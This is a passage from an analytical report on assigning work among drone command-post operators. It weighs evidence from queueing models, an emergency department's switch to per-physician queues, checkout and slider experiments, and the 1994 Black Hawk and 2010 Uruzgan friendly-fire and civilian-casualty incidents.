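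A team could reduce f by sending each referral to the operator who last handled the platform, unless that person is busy for too long. The Dutch motoring club kept four fifths of its calls in their own region with a similar rule. At the same proportion, the overhead for one-minute referrals would be about 4 percent, and two operators could share the work at up to about 92 percent utilisation. This estimate treats the overflow arrangement as a full pool, so it somewhat overstates the gain.

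When a whole drone is transferred, the new operator has to keep it longer for the transfer to be worthwhile. If a takeover took four minutes, the extra time that Porat's pairs needed to settle in, the receiver would have to keep the drone for about 39 minutes to hold the overhead to the break-even value at 80 percent utilisation, or 17 minutes at 50 percent. Four minutes is probably too high an estimate for a single takeover between people who already share a display, but crews that swap drones every few minutes would break even only if each takeover took a small fraction of that time.

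Nobody has yet established how these coordination costs grow in larger crews. Marshall, Sanderson and Neal (2023), in *A Multi-Method Approach To Work Design for Crew*, write that the best way to divide work among the crew of several remotely piloted aircraft is still unknown. *Evaluating the Effects of Task Load, Crew Size, and Work Design* (2025) uses a desktop simulation to study how coordinating aircraft between operators makes the work more complex.

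## An emergency department that replaced its shared queue

The experiments with operators and robots lasted minutes or hours, and most participants had only just learned the task. Hospital records cover trained staff over a longer period. In August 2008 an emergency department in California replaced its shared queue of waiting patients with a system that assigned each patient to a physician soon after arrival. Song, Tucker and Murrell (2013), in *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling*, compared patient records from before and after the change. Patients left the department sooner after the change, although queueing theory predicts that splitting a queue lengthens waits.

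The department belongs to the Kaiser Permanente hospital in South Sacramento. It had 41 beds and two to five physicians on duty, depending on the time of day, and average daily patients rose from 178 in 2007 to 212 in 2010. Its managers expected further growth and hoped that patients would move through faster if each physician was responsible for specific patients.

A triage nurse graded every patient from 1 (in need of immediate life-saving treatment) to 5 (least urgent). Patients in grades 1 to 3 usually went to the main area, and those in grades 4 and 5 to a rapid care area, which usually had one physician. Only the main area changed its queue.

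### Assignment at the bed and assignment at triage

Under the old system, patients returned to the waiting room after triage before being assigned a physician. When a bed came free, the nurse gave it to the most urgent patient and then assigned a physician. Under the new system, the nurse assigned the physician at triage. Each physician in the main area also had two nurses and a fixed set of six beds and two hallway stretchers. The physicians' computer screens, which had listed only their patients in beds, now also listed those in the waiting room.

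In both systems the nurse assigned patients to physicians in a set order, even when one physician had patients waiting and another had an empty bed. The journal version of the study calls this kind of rule a fairness constraint. It stopped physicians from picking the easy cases and kept fast physicians from being given extra patients. The main exception was that a colleague could take the next patient of a physician who was busy with a resuscitation. One physician recalled a day when three critical patients in a row went to the same person, and two colleagues each took one without being asked.

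The fixed order matters for the comparison with theory. Patients waited for a bed in a shared queue, but they never had a shared queue for physicians, so the old system already lacked part of the pooling gain. Taking turns also makes separate queues less costly, because it spaces out each person's cases. When two operators receive alternate referrals, the mean wait is

wait = τ × σ / (1 − σ), where σ = (1 + 4r − √(1 + 8r)) / 2

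Here σ is the probability that a referral finds its operator busy, τ is the mean handling time and r is the utilisation. With a mean handling time of one minute and 80 percent utilisation, the mean wait is 2.84 minutes when referrals alternate between the two operators, 4 minutes when they are assigned at random and 1.78 minutes with a shared queue. Alternating achieves about half of the pooling gain. The formula does not describe the hospital exactly, because a physician treats several patients at once. But it suggests that the hospital gave up less by splitting its queue than a team would by moving from a full shared pool to sectors.

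### The comparison with the rapid care area

Song and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences to separate the new system's effect on patients' stays from the effects of other changes in those years. They measured how stays in the main area changed after August 2008 and subtracted the change over the same period in the rapid care area, where patients still had no physician until staff called them to an examination room. The method assumes that without the new system, stays in both areas would have followed parallel trends.

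The department treated 243,248 patients between March 2007 and July 2010, and the December 2013 draft covers 231,081 of them. It excludes, among others, grade 1 patients, trauma patients, people who left before seeing a physician, and stays of more than 48 hours. A stay lasted from arrival until discharge, or until the physician requested a ward bed. Song and colleagues compared percentage changes because the average stay was 248 minutes in the main area and 96 in rapid care. They also adjusted for age, urgency, crowding, time trends and lasting differences between physicians.

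Song and colleagues found that stays in the main area fell by about 12 percent when they looked at that area alone, and by 10 percent relative to the rapid care area. An earlier draft, *The Impact of Pooling on Throughput Time in Discretionary Work Settings* (Song, Tucker and Murrell, 2013), gave 9 percent, based on 234,334 patients. The final version, *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling*, published in *Management Science* in 2015, gives 17 percent.

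| Version | Fall in length of stay | Time saved by a patient of medium severity | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2013 draft | 9% | 25 minutes | Loafing, and better use of shared resources |
| December 2013 draft | 10% | 32 minutes | Loafing |
| 2015 journal article | 17% | 39 minutes | Ownership of patients and resources |

All three versions found shorter stays, but the percentage estimate nearly doubled between the first draft and the last, while the reduction in minutes did not grow in proportion. Together, these figures imply that the typical medium-severity patient stayed about 280 minutes in the first version, 320 in the second and 230 in the third, so the researchers must have changed the sample, the definition of a stay or the way they calculated the typical patient. The size of the effect therefore depends on such choices, and 10 percent and 17 percent are both plausible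 estimates from the same records.

The journal article also reports that the wait to see a physician fell by 9 percent, or about four minutes, relative to the comparison group. Nearly all of the 39 minutes saved therefore came after a physician had started seeing the patient. The wait may have fallen because faster treatment frees beds sooner. Staff still saw the loss that theory predicts. One physician remembered the early weeks of the new system as difficult because "sometimes there were patients in the waiting room when there was an open bed".

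Song told Knowledge at Wharton that the department could see about 30 more patients a day with the same resources. The December draft estimates that the new system saved 107 patient-hours a day, which is 32 minutes multiplied by all 200 daily patients. Only 68 percent of patients went to the main area, which reduces the estimate to about 73 hours.

### What else changed at the hospital

The department was already reorganising when the records begin. *Applying Lean*, by Murrell, Offerman and Kauffman, describes a faster triage and a new area for minor cases, both introduced on 1 February 2007. In the following months the average stay fell from 4.2 to 3.6 hours, and the share of patients who left without seeing a physician fell from 4.5 to 1.5 percent. The department had made these gains by August 2007, a year before the queue changed, so they cannot explain the drop after August 2008. But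 the new area for minor cases is the rapid care area that later served as the comparison group, and its hours changed. *Applying Lean* describes it as open from 8 am to 2 pm, while the December 2013 draft describes it as closed only from 11 pm to 7 am.

If the longer hours began around August 2008, they would have moved minor cases out of the main area and freed beds there. The statistical adjustment for urgency corrects for the changed mix of patients but not for the extra beds. Song and colleagues report that more of the minor cases went to rapid care after the change. Staff told them in interviews that nothing else had affected only one of the two areas.

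Murrell later credited another measure with a similar saving. In Healthcare Innovation's *How Eliminating Waste and Opening Data Helped Kaiser South Sacramento* (2015), she says that showing staff their performance figures shortened stays by 10 percent, mostly because the slower people sped up. The article gives no date for this change. Song and colleagues name such feedback as a subject for future research, which suggests, but does not prove, that the change came after their study.

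The best protection against such explanations is to compare only short periods before and after the change. When Song and colleagues kept only the three months on either side of August 2008, stays still fell by at least 7 percent, which slower developments can hardly explain. Two of those developments, growing patient numbers and more serious illness among the main area's patients, would have lengthened stays there.

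The researchers also checked whether physicians had saved time by doing less. Patients were no less likely to have an X-ray or a laboratory test, and no more likely to go to a ward. Deaths in the department became less likely, and the share of patients who returned within 48 hours barely changed, from 2.92 to 2.85 percent. Physicians' shifts did not get longer. These checks are fairly coarse. The records show whether a patient had any laboratory test but not how many, so physicians could have ordered fewer tests per patient without the researchers detecting it.

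Treatment in rapid care, the comparison area, took significantly longer after August 2008, which Song and colleagues think may have happened because managers were concentrating on the main area. Because the comparison subtracts the change in rapid care from the change in the main area, it exaggerates how much faster treatment became in the main area. Total stays in rapid care did not increase, so the headline result still holds.

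### Loafing or ownership

Both 2013 drafts explain the result mainly by social loafing. The hospital paid physicians a flat rate per shift and gave them no new patients in the last two hours. Under the old system, patients still in the waiting room at that cutoff went to the next physician to come on duty. A physician who slowed down before the cutoff kept beds occupied and left more patients to the next physician. Under the new system, patients in the waiting room were already assigned to physicians, so slowing down only delayed a physician's own work.

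Wang and Zhou reject this explanation because the nurse assigned patients in a fixed order, so a physician's share of the work did not depend on speed. Their argument is nearly right, but a physician who kept a bed occupied for longer did delay the next patient. With four physicians taking turns, that patient would have gone to the slow physician only about one time in four, so about three quarters of the relief from loafing went to colleagues.

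The data contain only slight evidence of loafing. If physicians used to slow down before the cutoff, the new system should have raised their discharges most in the two hours before it. Discharges did rise more in those hours than in the final two hours of the shift, but only by 0.05 patients an hour, or one extra patient in ten shifts. That difference is too small to explain a 10% reduction in length of stay.

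The journal article instead attributes the gain to ownership, based on interviews and observation. One physician told the researchers that before the change, the physician had no control over who came into an empty bed and often sat idle while patients were in the waiting room. Afterwards, the physician made sure that tests and treatments happened so that current patients could leave and the next could come in. Song says in the Knowledge at Wharton interview that physicians began to call for test results instead of waiting for them to arrive. The physician is away from the patient for most of a four-hour stay, so a few early phone calls can save more time than working faster could.

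The hospital changed several things at once, and nobody has cleanly separated their effects. Physicians received their patients earlier, could see them on a list, and had their own beds and nurses. The March draft tries to separate the effect of sharing patients from that of sharing resources, and finds that each was associated with longer stays. It argues that when nurses and equipment are open to all, a fast worker may use more of them than is good for the department. If that is right, part of the benefit came from dividing the nurses and beds, and assigning cases early would not produce that part.

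The December draft also describes a 2013 study by Chan in which emergency physicians worked more slowly when a triage nurse assigned patients than when the physicians divided them among themselves. Chan attributes this to physicians putting off discharges to look busy and avoid the next patient. Having someone else assign the work therefore does not by itself create ownership.

### Checkouts, sliders and online experiments

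The Shanghai supermarket provides a test of shared queues without ownership, because cashiers have no say in how customers move through the store. Wang and Zhou analysed 4,305 checkouts from two days in June 2014, which took 77 seconds on average. The store assigned cashiers to tills at random, and customers in shared and separate queues bought similar baskets. Cashiers received a bonus for each transaction, which gave those with a shared queue a reason to speed up and take customers from their neighbours, but they still worked more slowly than cashiers with separate queues. Wang and Zhou expect that with a higher bonus, this competition would outweigh the slowdown.

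They also cite a 1986 study in which judges who each had their own list of cases seemed to finish them sooner, but the effect was not statistically significant.

*Humans Are Not Machines* (Shunko, Niederhoff and Rosokha, 2018) tested the queue's effect in a controlled experiment. Each participant played one of four cashiers, with a computer simulating the other three, and for each customer set five sliders to the prices of five groceries. Servers worked faster when they could see their queue better, as Purdue University's summary of the study reported, but slower when they shared a single queue. Participants in the online version, who received a flat payment, took a median of 15.63 seconds per customer with separate queues and 18.00 seconds with a single one, a slowdown of 15 percent (p = 0.027).

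Two larger replications did not find this slowdown. One team at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and another at Cornell and the University of South Carolina reran the online version with the original instructions (Long and Tong, 2023, *Replication Report for "Humans Are Not Machines"*).

| Experiment | Participants | Separate queues | Single queue | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, online | 113 | 15.63 s | 18.00 s | 0.027 |
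| First repetition | 246 | 21.72 s | 21.94 s | 0.444 |
| Second repetition | 252 | 24.60 s | 24.24 s | 0.430 |

The two repetitions paid participants $3 instead of the original $1.25. Participants worked much more slowly in both conditions than in the original, so they also faced longer queues. Combining the repetitions using their published standard errors gives a difference of almost exactly zero, plus or minus about 2.5 seconds. The original difference of 2.4 seconds falls just inside that margin, so the repetitions make a large effect unlikely but don't rule out a moderate one. They also did not repeat the other version of the original experiment, which used participants in a university laboratory.

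Song later returned to the question with Armony and Roels. Their 2021 paper, *Pooling Queues with Strategic Servers*, uses a game-theoretic model, in which each server's best choice depends on what the others do, to study how a sense of ownership over customers changes the value of pooling. According to NYU Stern's *Can More Lines Really Result in Less Waiting?*, they concluded that separate queues shorten waits only in knowledge-intensive work where people feel personally responsible for a customer. The model agrees with the hospital result because it was built on an idea that came from the hospital, so it does not test that result.

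*Queue Configurations and Operational Performance* (Song, Armony and Roels, 2024) compared separate and shared queues in two online experiments set in health care. When the queue changed during the experiment, participants with separate queues worked faster than those with a shared one, and the quality of their work did not suffer. This was partly because they had a better idea of how many people were waiting, while participants with a shared queue more often underestimated their load.

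Contrary to expectation, participants who felt ownership, or responsibility for the people waiting, were slower. The researchers attribute this to distraction from the person they were serving. When a separate queue later became a shared one, participants kept their speed and their awareness of the queue's length but lost the feeling of ownership.

This fits the hospital case. A physician can help a waiting patient by hurrying a test or freeing a bed, so concern for the queue is useful. When the only way to help the next person is to finish with the current one, the same concern is only a distraction.

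### From patients to referrals

Song and colleagues expect separate queues to help when workers can see their own workload, can influence how fast cases move, and gain something from moving them faster. Operators in a command post would often meet the first condition, since software can show each of them a list. They are also likely to be on a salary, as the physicians were, and so would earn nothing extra for handling more cases. In a shared pool, a slow operator would then leave more work for the others, like the simulated partner who sometimes ignored the queue.

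The second condition holds for only some referrals. An operator who has to judge a building may need older footage, a second drone's view or an answer from an analyst elsewhere. If the referral is assigned to an operator on arrival, that operator can request these while still working on an earlier case. The hospital saved time through this sort of preparation. A blurred shape that takes one minute to identify needs no such requests, so its owner can't do anything useful before reaching it. Song says in the same interview that shared queues are probably still more efficient where workers have little discretion.

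The percentages do not transfer either. The hospital measured a stay of several hours, most of it spent on beds, tests and other people, while the waiting formulas need the time that a referral occupies an operator. For short referrals the supermarket is the closer match, and its slowdown is large enough to matter. At 80 percent utilisation, referrals wait longer for two operators with separate queues than for a shared pool, unless pooling adds about 10 percent to handling times. If the two operators take alternate referrals, that threshold drops to just over 6 percent, slightly less than the net slowdown of the Shanghai cashiers. A post that gives each referral to the next operator in turn could therefore match a shared pool whose operators slow down as much as those cashiers did. The failed repetitions of the online slider experiment are a reason to measure the slowdown among the post's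 own operators before relying on it.

The evidence is stronger for showing operators their queue than for dividing it. The 2024 experiments and the original slider study both found that people work faster when they know how much work is waiting. The effect may wear off if a surge lasts. Wang and Zhou cite hospital research in which staff sped up during a short rise in workload but slowed down when it continued.

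Staff can also work faster by being careless. Song and colleagues mention a study in which bank staff skipped steps in approving loans when they were busy. The hospital could check for this using X-rays, deaths and returning patients, but a command post may never learn that an operator wrongly dismissed a shape beside the road. The command post would need to slip referrals with known answers into the queue and compare error rates before and after a change to the queue.

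The hospital evidence doesn't cover platforms that send several referrals about the same case. A patient stayed with one physician until discharge or the end of the shift, but a drone may send three referrals about the same truck within an hour. Assigning referrals in rotation would give them to three people. Sending them all to the first operator keeps the case with one person, but it breaks the fixed order, which guaranteed that working slowly would not reduce an operator's share of cases. If a supervisor then evens out the workload by giving new cases to whoever looks least busy, operators have the same reason to look busy as the physicians in Chan's study.

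## The 1994 Black Hawk shootdown: a handoff that did not happen

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Controllers on a radar aircraft were in radio contact with both flights. The helicopter crews had told the controllers their destination, and the fighter pilots twice reported an unknown contact, but nobody on the radar aircraft warned the fighter pilots that it might be friendly.

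An Air Force accident investigation board took testimony from 137 witnesses and reported within six weeks. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which carried out investigations for the US Congress, then reviewed the board's work in *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), which draws on interviews with more than 160 people and corrects the board on several points. The printed edition, *Review of USAF Investigation of Fratricide Incident*, includes the full opinion of the board's president.

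### How the crew divided the work

The flights were part of Operation Provide Comfort, a multinational effort to protect Kurds in northern Iraq. It barred Iraqi aircraft from a no-fly zone north of the 36th parallel. The radar aircraft, an Airborne Warning and Control System (AWACS), circled over Turkey just outside the zone.

In the AWACS crew, the en route controller handled the operation's aircraft on their way to and from the zone, and the zone controller handled those inside it. Each used a separate radio frequency. When an aircraft entered the zone, its pilot had to change frequency and the en route controller had to hand the aircraft off to the zone controller.

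A senior director supervised the controllers. A surveillance officer led the technicians who tracked aircraft that were not part of the operation, and a mission crew commander was in charge of everyone. The aircraft also carried an officer called the airborne command element, who represented the operation's air commanders and had the authority to stop fighters from engaging.

It was the crew's first day working together. Leveson, Allen and Storey report in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* that the crew had trained in one simulator session instead of the required two, with some members absent. The mission crew commander had flown only once in the previous three months and was not currently qualified. Experienced staff flew along to advise new crews and make up for such gaps, but during the helicopters' flight one of these advisers was taking a break in the galley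 and another was napping.

### From the border to the shootdown

Eflein's *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations* gives a chronology in what appears to be Greenwich Mean Time, three hours behind local time. The Black Hawks radioed the AWACS at 0612 as they crossed into Iraq, and landed six minutes later at Zakhu, a town just inside the zone. Fighters were supposed to sweep the zone before anyone else entered, but commanders had made an exception for helicopter trips to Zakhu, and nobody had told the fighter pilots.

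At 0654 the helicopters took off again for Irbil, deep inside the zone. The crews reported their destination to the en route controller by its code name. The controller did not know which town it meant and did not look it up.

The helicopters were still on the en route frequency, so they could not hear the fighters. They were also still sending the identification code for flights over Turkey. Helicopter crews customarily kept both settings inside the zone, and nobody on the AWACS told them to change. Controllers also customarily left helicopters with the en route controller. Leveson and colleagues suggest that two handoffs for a short flight across the border probably seemed inefficient. A boundary call took 17 seconds in Saephan and Sadler's simulator, so skipping the two handoffs may have saved about half a minute per visit.

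The crew also lost the helicopters on their screens. The surveillance officer had labelled the track with an H, but the radar and transponder returns faded when the helicopters flew into the mountains. The computer kept moving the track at its last known speed and direction, without the H. At one point the H appeared on the screen, not attached to any track. The surveillance officer put an arrow on the senior director's screen to ask about it, but got no response, and the arrow disappeared after 60 seconds.

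The senior director later testified that the crew assumed the helicopters had landed. Commanders on the ground received the same picture, so the crew removed the symbol to avoid showing them a false position. The picture then incorrectly showed no helicopters.

The F-15s entered the zone at 0720 and reported to the zone controller. Their pilots expected to be the first aircraft there. The daily flight order listed the helicopters only as flying "as required", and the summary sheet the pilots carried left them out. At 0722 the lead pilot reported a low, slow contact. The zone controller answered "clean there", meaning he saw nothing at that position. By then the helicopters had been in the air for 28 minutes, long enough to cover about 60 nautical miles at their reported speed of 130 knots, but the en route controller thought they were still near the border.

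About a minute later, the AWACS began to receive friendly transponder replies from the helicopters. According to GAO, these came intermittently for three minutes and continuously for two more. In the last two minutes before the shootdown, the replies were too close to the fighters' returns for the crew to tell them apart.

When the lead pilot reported the contact again, a controller answered "hits there", meaning an unidentified radar return. "Paints there" would have meant the aircraft was sending a friendly reply. Eflein attributes this answer to the zone controller, while Leveson and colleagues attribute it to the en route controller. If Leveson and colleagues are right, the fighters were speaking to the one person known to have talked to the helicopters.

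The lead pilot flew past the helicopters at about 450 knots and reported two Hinds, attack helicopters that Iraq flew. The zone controller replied "copy Hinds". At 0729 the lead pilot told the AWACS that he was engaging. He fired about a minute later, and his wingman then shot down the other helicopter.

### Why nobody gave the warning

The table shows what five of the officers on the AWACS knew and whom each could have thought responsible for the helicopters or the unknown contact. The last column is partly inference, because the officers testified mainly about their own duties.

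| Officer | What he knew or could see | Who else seemed responsible |
|---|---|---|
| En route controller | Had spoken to the helicopters, but thought they were near the border | The zone controller, who handled the fighters and the rest of the zone |
| Zone controller | Heard the fighters' reports, but had received no handoff of the helicopters | The en route controller, who customarily kept helicopters |
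| Surveillance officer | Had labelled the helicopters' track and asked about the loose symbol | The controllers, because surveillance staff thought their own area lay south of the 36th parallel |
| Senior director | Had access to the friendly replies, but assumed the helicopters had landed | The surveillance staff, whom the controllers expected to identify unknown aircraft |
| Airborne command element | Knew of the intercept and was considering whether it was an Iraqi trap | The pilots, whom he expected to ask for guidance before firing |

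Each officer had some reason to believe that the case belonged to someone else, so no one took it, much as Charlie's teammates in Team-RESCHU left a contact unclaimed. But Air Force regulations made surveillance staff responsible for tracking unknown aircraft throughout the zone.

The board's president found a broader confusion behind these individual ones. The controllers did not clearly understand what support each of them owed the helicopters, and they shared a view that helicopter flights were not really part of the operation. Given that view, even a perfect division of the operation's aircraft would have left no controller responsible for the helicopters.

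The task force commander made a similar assumption. He flew with an F-16 squadron whose briefings included helicopter schedules, and he concluded that every squadron received them. According to Leveson and colleagues, that squadron's leader had made a special effort to get the schedules because his pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet helicopters. The F-15 squadron, which did not fly such low missions, had not asked for them.

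The sources disagree about how much the crew knew. The board's president wrote that "controllers", in the plural, were aware that the helicopters had left Zakhu and were flying east into the zone. Leveson and colleagues conclude that most of those controlling the fighters did not know the helicopters were in the zone, and that the en route controller may have been the only exception. The officers who testified were facing possible prosecution, and it helped their defence to say that they did not know or that the task was not theirs.

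### Snook's account and its critics

Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000), the best-known study of the shootdown, explains the crew's inaction partly by diffusion of responsibility. People are less likely to act on a problem when they can leave it to others. On this view, the extra supervisors and advisers on the AWACS gave less protection than their number suggested. Snook also describes "practical drift", in which everyday practice gradually moves away from written procedure. The helicopters' unchanged frequency and code fit this description.

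Leveson and colleagues accept that practice had drifted but dispute Snook's explanation of the missing handoff. By their account, he attributes it to a failed computer terminal that interfered with communication between the en route and zone controllers. They object that en route controllers normally kept control of the helicopters even when the two controllers sat in their usual places next to each other. Sitting together, they might have mentioned the helicopters in passing, but nothing guaranteed it. The objection seems strong, since the custom of keeping control explains why nobody on board noticed that the handoff was missing. The practice had seemed safe because helicopters rarely went far into the zone.

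Diffusion of responsibility also requires people to know about a problem. It fits the airborne command element, who knew of the intercept and waited for the pilots to ask him. It may fit the surveillance officer, who noticed the loose symbol and did not follow up the unanswered arrow. It does not fit the zone controller if he had never heard of the helicopters. In that case, he was like an operator in Gao and Cummings's matrix who makes a reasonable decision from a wrong belief.

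When a crew knows about a problem but waits, the remedy is to name one person who must act. Making a controller more accountable would not tell him about helicopters he has never heard of. He needs a handoff or a display that shows them.

### The pilots' part

The fighter pilots also made serious errors. The lead pilot told GAO that he looked at the helicopters for three or four seconds, and the wingman for two or three. The board found that they were unlikely to see the American markings because they flew too fast, too high and too far away. External fuel tanks made the Black Hawks look more like Hinds, and neither pilot had received recent, adequate training in recognising aircraft.

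The two pilots also misunderstood each other, and neither completed the identification check they shared. The lead asked the wingman to confirm the identification, and the wingman answered "tally two". The lead took this as confirmation, but the wingman later said he had meant only that he saw two helicopters. The officer who investigated the charges against the wingman concluded that the lead had probably announced the attack before this answer, relieving the wingman of the duty to identify the helicopters himself. The accident board thought the lead had reasonably relied on the answer.

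Standing orders required the pilots to report any intercept of an unidentified aircraft to the officer serving as airborne command element. A week earlier, other F-15 pilots had at first ignored an order from that officer's colleague to break off an engagement, and the director of air operations had then repeated the rule to the F-15 detachment's representative. Officials told GAO that the helicopters posed no threat and there was no reason to hurry. The mission director said the fighters could have flown back to Turkish airspace, refuelled and returned before the helicopters left the zone. The task force commander suspected that the pilots rushed partly because the F-16 squadrons had made all the recent kills and two F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes after them.

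GAO considered it hard to predict whether a direct call to the command element would have changed the outcome. The officer in that role already knew of the intercept, but he testified that he did not expect the pilots to act so quickly and did not think they had committed to an attack. A direct question would at least have required him to answer.

### Identification equipment and rules of engagement

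Another explanation is that the identification equipment failed. A fighter can send a radio query to an unknown aircraft, whose transponder replies with a code. The board's president said the fighters got no reply in one mode, Mode I, because the helicopters were using the code for Turkey. A later Air Force analysis, which GAO accepted, found that with the settings the pilots described for several of their queries, the fighters should have received some reply whatever code the helicopters used. The lead pilot also saw a friendly reply in the encrypted Mode IV for about a second, then none, which nobody has explained.

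The equipment was therefore probably part of the cause, but it does not excuse the AWACS crew. Their aircraft was receiving friendly replies from the helicopters while the fighters reported none, and they could have told the fighter pilots.

Eflein looks instead at the rules of engagement, which allowed pilots to destroy any Iraqi military aircraft in the zone once they had identified it. She argues that narrower rules, such as requiring a hostile act or clear evidence of hostile intent, could have prevented the accident. The helicopters were flying away from the area the operation protected, and both fighter pilots testified that they did not feel threatened. Under narrower rules, misidentifying the helicopters would not have been enough to justify firing.

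These explanations are compatible, because each describes a safeguard that could have stopped the attack. A warning from the AWACS would probably have prevented the deaths, and a second, slower pass might have too. An Air Force task force named two individual breakdowns, the AWACS crew's failure to provide an accurate picture of the air and the pilots' misidentification of the helicopters. Of the 14 officers the Air Force investigated, only the senior director was court-martialed, and he was acquitted.

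### Boundaries and overlapping supervision

The shootdown provides no evidence on the gain from pooling or on how a shared pool would have performed. The fighter pilots' calls resemble referrals, since the pilots could not identify a contact and asked people with more information. But the controllers had no shared queue, and the problem was the content of their answers, which came quickly.

The shootdown provides more direct evidence about sector assignment. Dividing work by area gives each platform an owner only while everyone agrees on where it is and who has accepted it. The helicopters crossed a sector boundary, but the crew's routine did not ensure that they were formally handed off. The same gap could arise if a drone drifts out of one operator's sector but stays labeled as that operator's.

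Supervision on the AWACS was closer to a shared pool, in that several officers could see the same information and any of them could have spoken up. But a pool usually has a list of open cases, and the supervisors had no such list. The nearest thing to an open case was the unanswered arrow, which disappeared after a minute.

Within days, commanders began adding helicopter flight times to the daily order, fitting the helicopters with radios that could reach the fighters, and defining the AWACS crew's duties more precisely. They also required spoken confirmation of a working Mode IV reply from every aircraft before it entered the zone, so a controller has to notice each entry. Command-post software could do the same for handoffs by keeping a drone on the outgoing operator's list, and showing it to both operators, until the receiving operator accepts it.

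## The 2010 Uruzgan airstrike: uneven knowledge across a distributed team

The AWACS crew worked in one aircraft and never put together what its members knew about the Black Hawks. Sixteen years later, on 21 February 2010, Americans in Nevada, Florida and Afghanistan watched a convoy of three vehicles in Uruzgan province, southern Afghanistan, for three and a half hours. They discussed it constantly but still mistook the civilians in it for Taliban fighters, and two US Army helicopters fired on the vehicles. The officer who cleared the attack commanded a Special Forces team in the village of Khod and believed the vehicles were bringing fighters to surround his men.

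Major General Timothy McHale of the US Army led the investigation, and U.S. Forces-Afghanistan summarized it in *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). The Department of Defense released the investigation file a year later, in the 28 parts indexed in ACLU's *Uruzgan Investigation* (2011). *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) contains the radio and cockpit conversations, which the Los Angeles Times obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The geographer Derek Gregory uses this material to reconstruct the night in a long blog essay, beginning with the first hours in *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (Geographical Imaginations, 2020).

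The number of dead is still uncertain. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan reported "up to 23" killed and 12 injured, out of more than 30 people in the vehicles. The Los Angeles Times (2011) reported at least 15 dead. David Swanson, writing for the campaign group World Beyond War, gives the survivors' count as 23 and a US military count as 15 or 16. Gregory notes in Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)* that the United States made 23 compensation payments and flew 12 survivors to hospital, which fits the higher figure but does not prove it.

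### What each part of the team could see

The Special Forces team landed near Khod at about 0300 local time with some 50 Afghan police and soldiers, to look for a workshop that made roadside bombs. Their orders barred them from searching before 0615. While they waited, they intercepted Taliban radio messages calling fighters together. At 0454 the crew of an AC-130 gunship reported vehicles five or six kilometres away. The gunship's sensors showed people only as warm spots, so its commander asked the crew of a Predator drone to take a closer look. The gunship ran low on fuel and left at 0534.

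| Part of the team | What they could see | What they were told, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Drone crew, Nevada | The best copy of the video, mostly of the leading vehicle | Analysts' reports by text chat, the ground team's fears by radio |
| Video analysts, Florida | A poorer copy of the video, and digital maps | The drone crew's comments by chat |
| Ground commander and his air controller, Khod | Neither the vehicles nor the video | The drone pilot's descriptions by radio, and intercepted Taliban messages |
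| Helicopter crews | No video | An emergency call through their base, then the air controller's briefing by radio |
| Command post, Kandahar | The video on large screens, and maps | The ground commander's reports by radio and satellite phone, and the analysts' chat |
| Higher command post, Bagram | The video on a large screen | Reports from its own staff, chat and radio traffic |

The air controller, an Air Force sergeant, relayed everything between the ground commander and the aircraft but had no direct link to the analysts. According to an extract from the book *Kill Chain* in HuffPost, one analyst watched the screen while another typed conclusions, which went to a screener and then by chat to the drone crew's intelligence coordinator. The coordinator read them aloud to the pilot, who decided what to radio to the controller. An observation could therefore pass between people six times before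 it reached the commander.

The video was poor. The drone's camera had a narrow field of view, and the crew usually kept it on the leading pickup, whose passengers were all men. The women and children were in the other two vehicles. Gregory cites an estimate that even at full magnification, the infrared video was about as sharp as the vision of a driver whom US law treats as blind.

Several people believed that someone else had a clearer view. The ground commander had left his portable video receiver behind, partly because he understood that analysts would be watching in colour on a ten-foot screen. The lead analyst told McHale that the quality of the video limited what her team could conclude. An air controller who testified thought Kandahar had a crystal-clear picture, but the commander there, Lieutenant Colonel Brian Petit, told Gregory that his staff relied more on the chat than on their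 "scratchy" video. The drone crew did not know that the ground commander had no video at all. These were wrong beliefs about what other people could see, whereas in Gao and Cummings's matrix operators hold wrong beliefs about each other's vehicles.

### The reports of children

The analysts began reporting children soon after the gunship left. Gregory's *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, on Geographical Imaginations, includes their messages and the drone crew's reactions.

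| Time | The analysts' report | What the pilot told the air controller |
|---|---|---|
| 0536 | At least one child near an SUV | Nothing yet |
| 0537 | The child was helping men load the SUV | Nothing yet |
| 0538 | Two children at the SUV, none seen at the pickup | Two "possible children" in the SUV, and a possible rifle in the pickup |
| 0540 | A man helped a child into the back of the SUV | At 0541, "potential use of human shields", after an apparent scuffle in the pickup |
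| About 0730 | 21 military-age males, no females, two possible children | The same, then "early teens" when the controller asked their age |
| Soon after | One adolescent | Only one adolescent |

The first report reached the controller in two minutes, so a measure of waiting time would have shown nothing wrong, but the report's content had changed along the way. The crew had reacted to the chat with disbelief. The sensor operator, who aimed the camera, doubted that children would be out at that hour, and the pilot complained that the analysts were quick to call children but not rifles. The pilot later told McHale that when his crew was unsure of an analyst's call, they passed it on as "possible". That is a reasonable way to express doubt, but he attributed the hedged version to the analysts, so the controller could not tell that the doubt was the crew's.

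Accounts of the original wording differ. A sergeant from the Bagram command post read the chat into the record, and none of the early messages included the word "possible". He still maintained that all reports of children before the strike were only of possible children. The cockpit transcript supports the messages as he read them, because the pilot asked at the time why the analyst had not said "possible child".

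The second change concerned age. The controller asked whether the children were teenagers or toddlers, which was in effect a referral that the analysts were best placed to answer. Without asking them, the sensor operator told the pilot the children looked about 12, and the pilot radioed "early teens". The analysts then agreed and reduced the number of children to one. The record doesn't show whether they had looked again or were deferring to the crew. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. The ground commander later told McHale that some of the Afghan forces working with him were no older than that.

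Captain Brad Cowan, the military lawyer at Kandahar, drew the opposite conclusion from the same reports. He reasoned that anyone recognisable as a child in such a poor picture must be quite young.

The helicopter crews seem to have heard nothing about children. According to a narrative passage reproduced in Dead Wild Roses' *5000 dollars and one goat* (2015), they were told only of at least three identified weapons and 21 military-age males before they were cleared to fire.

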